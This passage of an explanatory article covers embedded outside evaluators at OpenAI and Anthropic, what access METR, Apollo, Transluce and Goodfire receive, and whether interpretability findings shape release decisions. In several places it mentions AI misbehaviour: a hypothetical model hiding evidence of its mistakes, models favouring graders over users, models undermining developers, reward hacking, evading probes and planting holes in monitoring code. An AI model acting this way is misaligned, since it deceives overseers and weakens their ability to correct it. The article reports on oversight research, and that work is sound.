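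Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire while staff were still trying to understand the summer's breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI brought Goodfire in as an outside assessor instead.

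### What outside evaluators can inspect

Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving some of them early checkpoints of GPT-5 to test for abilities such as deception. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

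In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the evaluators use company equipment and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

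OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four assessors. The terms differ considerably, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show. (Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour.)

| Assessor at OpenAI | Access or task | Limits and audience |
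|---|---|---|
| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Apollo Research | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, and researchers | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, and past transcripts | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
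| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals for monitoring and debugging training runs | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose stated task is to analyse internals. OpenAI expects its own researchers to use Goodfire's findings to make safety improvements, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. The arrangement may still provide useful oversight, because the researchers who receive the findings can change the run. But it resembles what the 2020 interviews found, where the people who built a model were the main audience for explanations of it.

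The other assessors can learn a lot about training without reading activations. Suppose METR finds that a finished model deletes evidence of its mistakes, and has 64 checkpoints from the run. METR can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle one of whichever half contains the change, and so on. If the behaviour persists once it has appeared, METR will need about six tests to find when it began. It could then look at the tasks and rewards from that part of training.

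In earlier joint work on a related question, Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders. Apollo will now examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Apollo doubts that it has enough access to answer these questions. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, says in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce also says it has less access than an OpenAI employee has. It can request more during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

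Both groups negotiated the right to describe such limits publicly. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This matters for findings about internals, which are often technical and confidential. Readers who know that a redaction affected a conclusion can at least treat that conclusion with more caution.

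Evaluators also need to be able to use the access they get. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. For instance, an evaluator who receives activations but no labelled examples can't easily check whether a probe works.

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had noted in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Without such standards, a company could hire an auditor who never examines a model's internals.

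Signatories to the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give some independent evaluators access to their most capable models for monitoring after release. This access includes chains of thought where these exist. An evaluator would also need activations to run a probe or a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

### From a finding to a decision

Anthropic has published the most about internal evidence in its system cards, and it sometimes had this evidence before releasing the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the audit before Claude Opus 4.6's release, so decision-makers could in principle have acted on the results. The published consequences are limited. Anthropic fixed some problems in Mythos Preview's training but did not change training in response to grader awareness.

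Anthropic does not report in any of its published cases that an internal finding delayed or blocked a release. Not delaying or blocking a release may have been the right decision each time, since a fault can be mild or easy to fix. A finding can also affect a release without outsiders knowing, for example if engineers fix a problem early enough to keep the original date.

Still, a developer could make such influence visible by writing down in advance what would happen if a probe found something, as the K2 Team did for loss spikes. A similar rule for misconduct might pause an environment after reviewers confirm three serious cases, and name the person who can reopen it. The rule should depend on the confirmed behaviour rather than the probe's score, so that it doesn't reward models for merely evading the probe.

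Companies have little time for such decisions, but some have started to set aside more. In December 2026, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had delayed its next frontier pretraining run until at least January and introduced a 14-day wait before anyone can use newly trained frontier models for research. Engineers could use those two weeks to scan a model before other staff depend on it. The scan would improve oversight only if the person who receives the results can extend the wait.

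Among outside evaluators, Transluce has the clearest published route to people with authority. It can raise disputes with OpenAI's executives, and then with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, including those about internal models that the public will not see. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

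Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings don't influence development decisions. The same is true of tools that examine model internals, and it was true of the expert testers' warning about the sycophantic GPT-4o.

### Whether commercial demand helps safety

The optimistic view is that debugging gives companies tools and experience they need for safety work. A company that saves activations, runs probes across a training run and keeps usable checkpoints can look for deception with the same tools it uses to look for hallucinations. Its engineers also gain experience with misleading results. Nanda considers this experience one of the main things interpretability researchers have to offer, because investigations of real models are full of confounders. He argues that if a model puts a security hole in monitoring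 code, a company may not respond properly until someone can show whether the model was confused or had a worse motive.

Safety concerns can also create commercial demand directly. OpenAI talked with Goodfire while its own staff were trying to explain security breaches, and the assignment that followed covers alignment as well as debugging. Goodfire's probes for reward hacking would have been harder to sell if customers did not fear such incidents.

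The pessimistic view is that paying customers will steer the tools towards faults that lower a model's scores. Most of the uses Goodfire advertises for Silico involve such faults. A customer can measure whether a repair made a robot or a protein model more accurate, so the seller gets clear feedback and a reason to improve that feature. If the tool misses a case of deception, the customer may not complain, and the seller would then have little idea that the tool failed.

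A tool that works for debugging may also fail under the conditions that matter for safety. The probes in Goodfire's hallucination experiment still worked after training, but they might not work after training on a task that rewards cheating. Selling the same probe for both purposes would hide this difference unless the seller tested it separately for each purpose.

The evidence that skills and equipment carry over between performance and safety work is stronger than the evidence that the tools already work well for safety. Simple probes and steering vectors move easily from one purpose to the other because engineers build them in the same way and need only different examples. The testing does not carry over automatically. A performance team can stop when the model's scores improve, but a safety team has to find out what its probe missed, and few customers have a commercial reason to pay for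 that.
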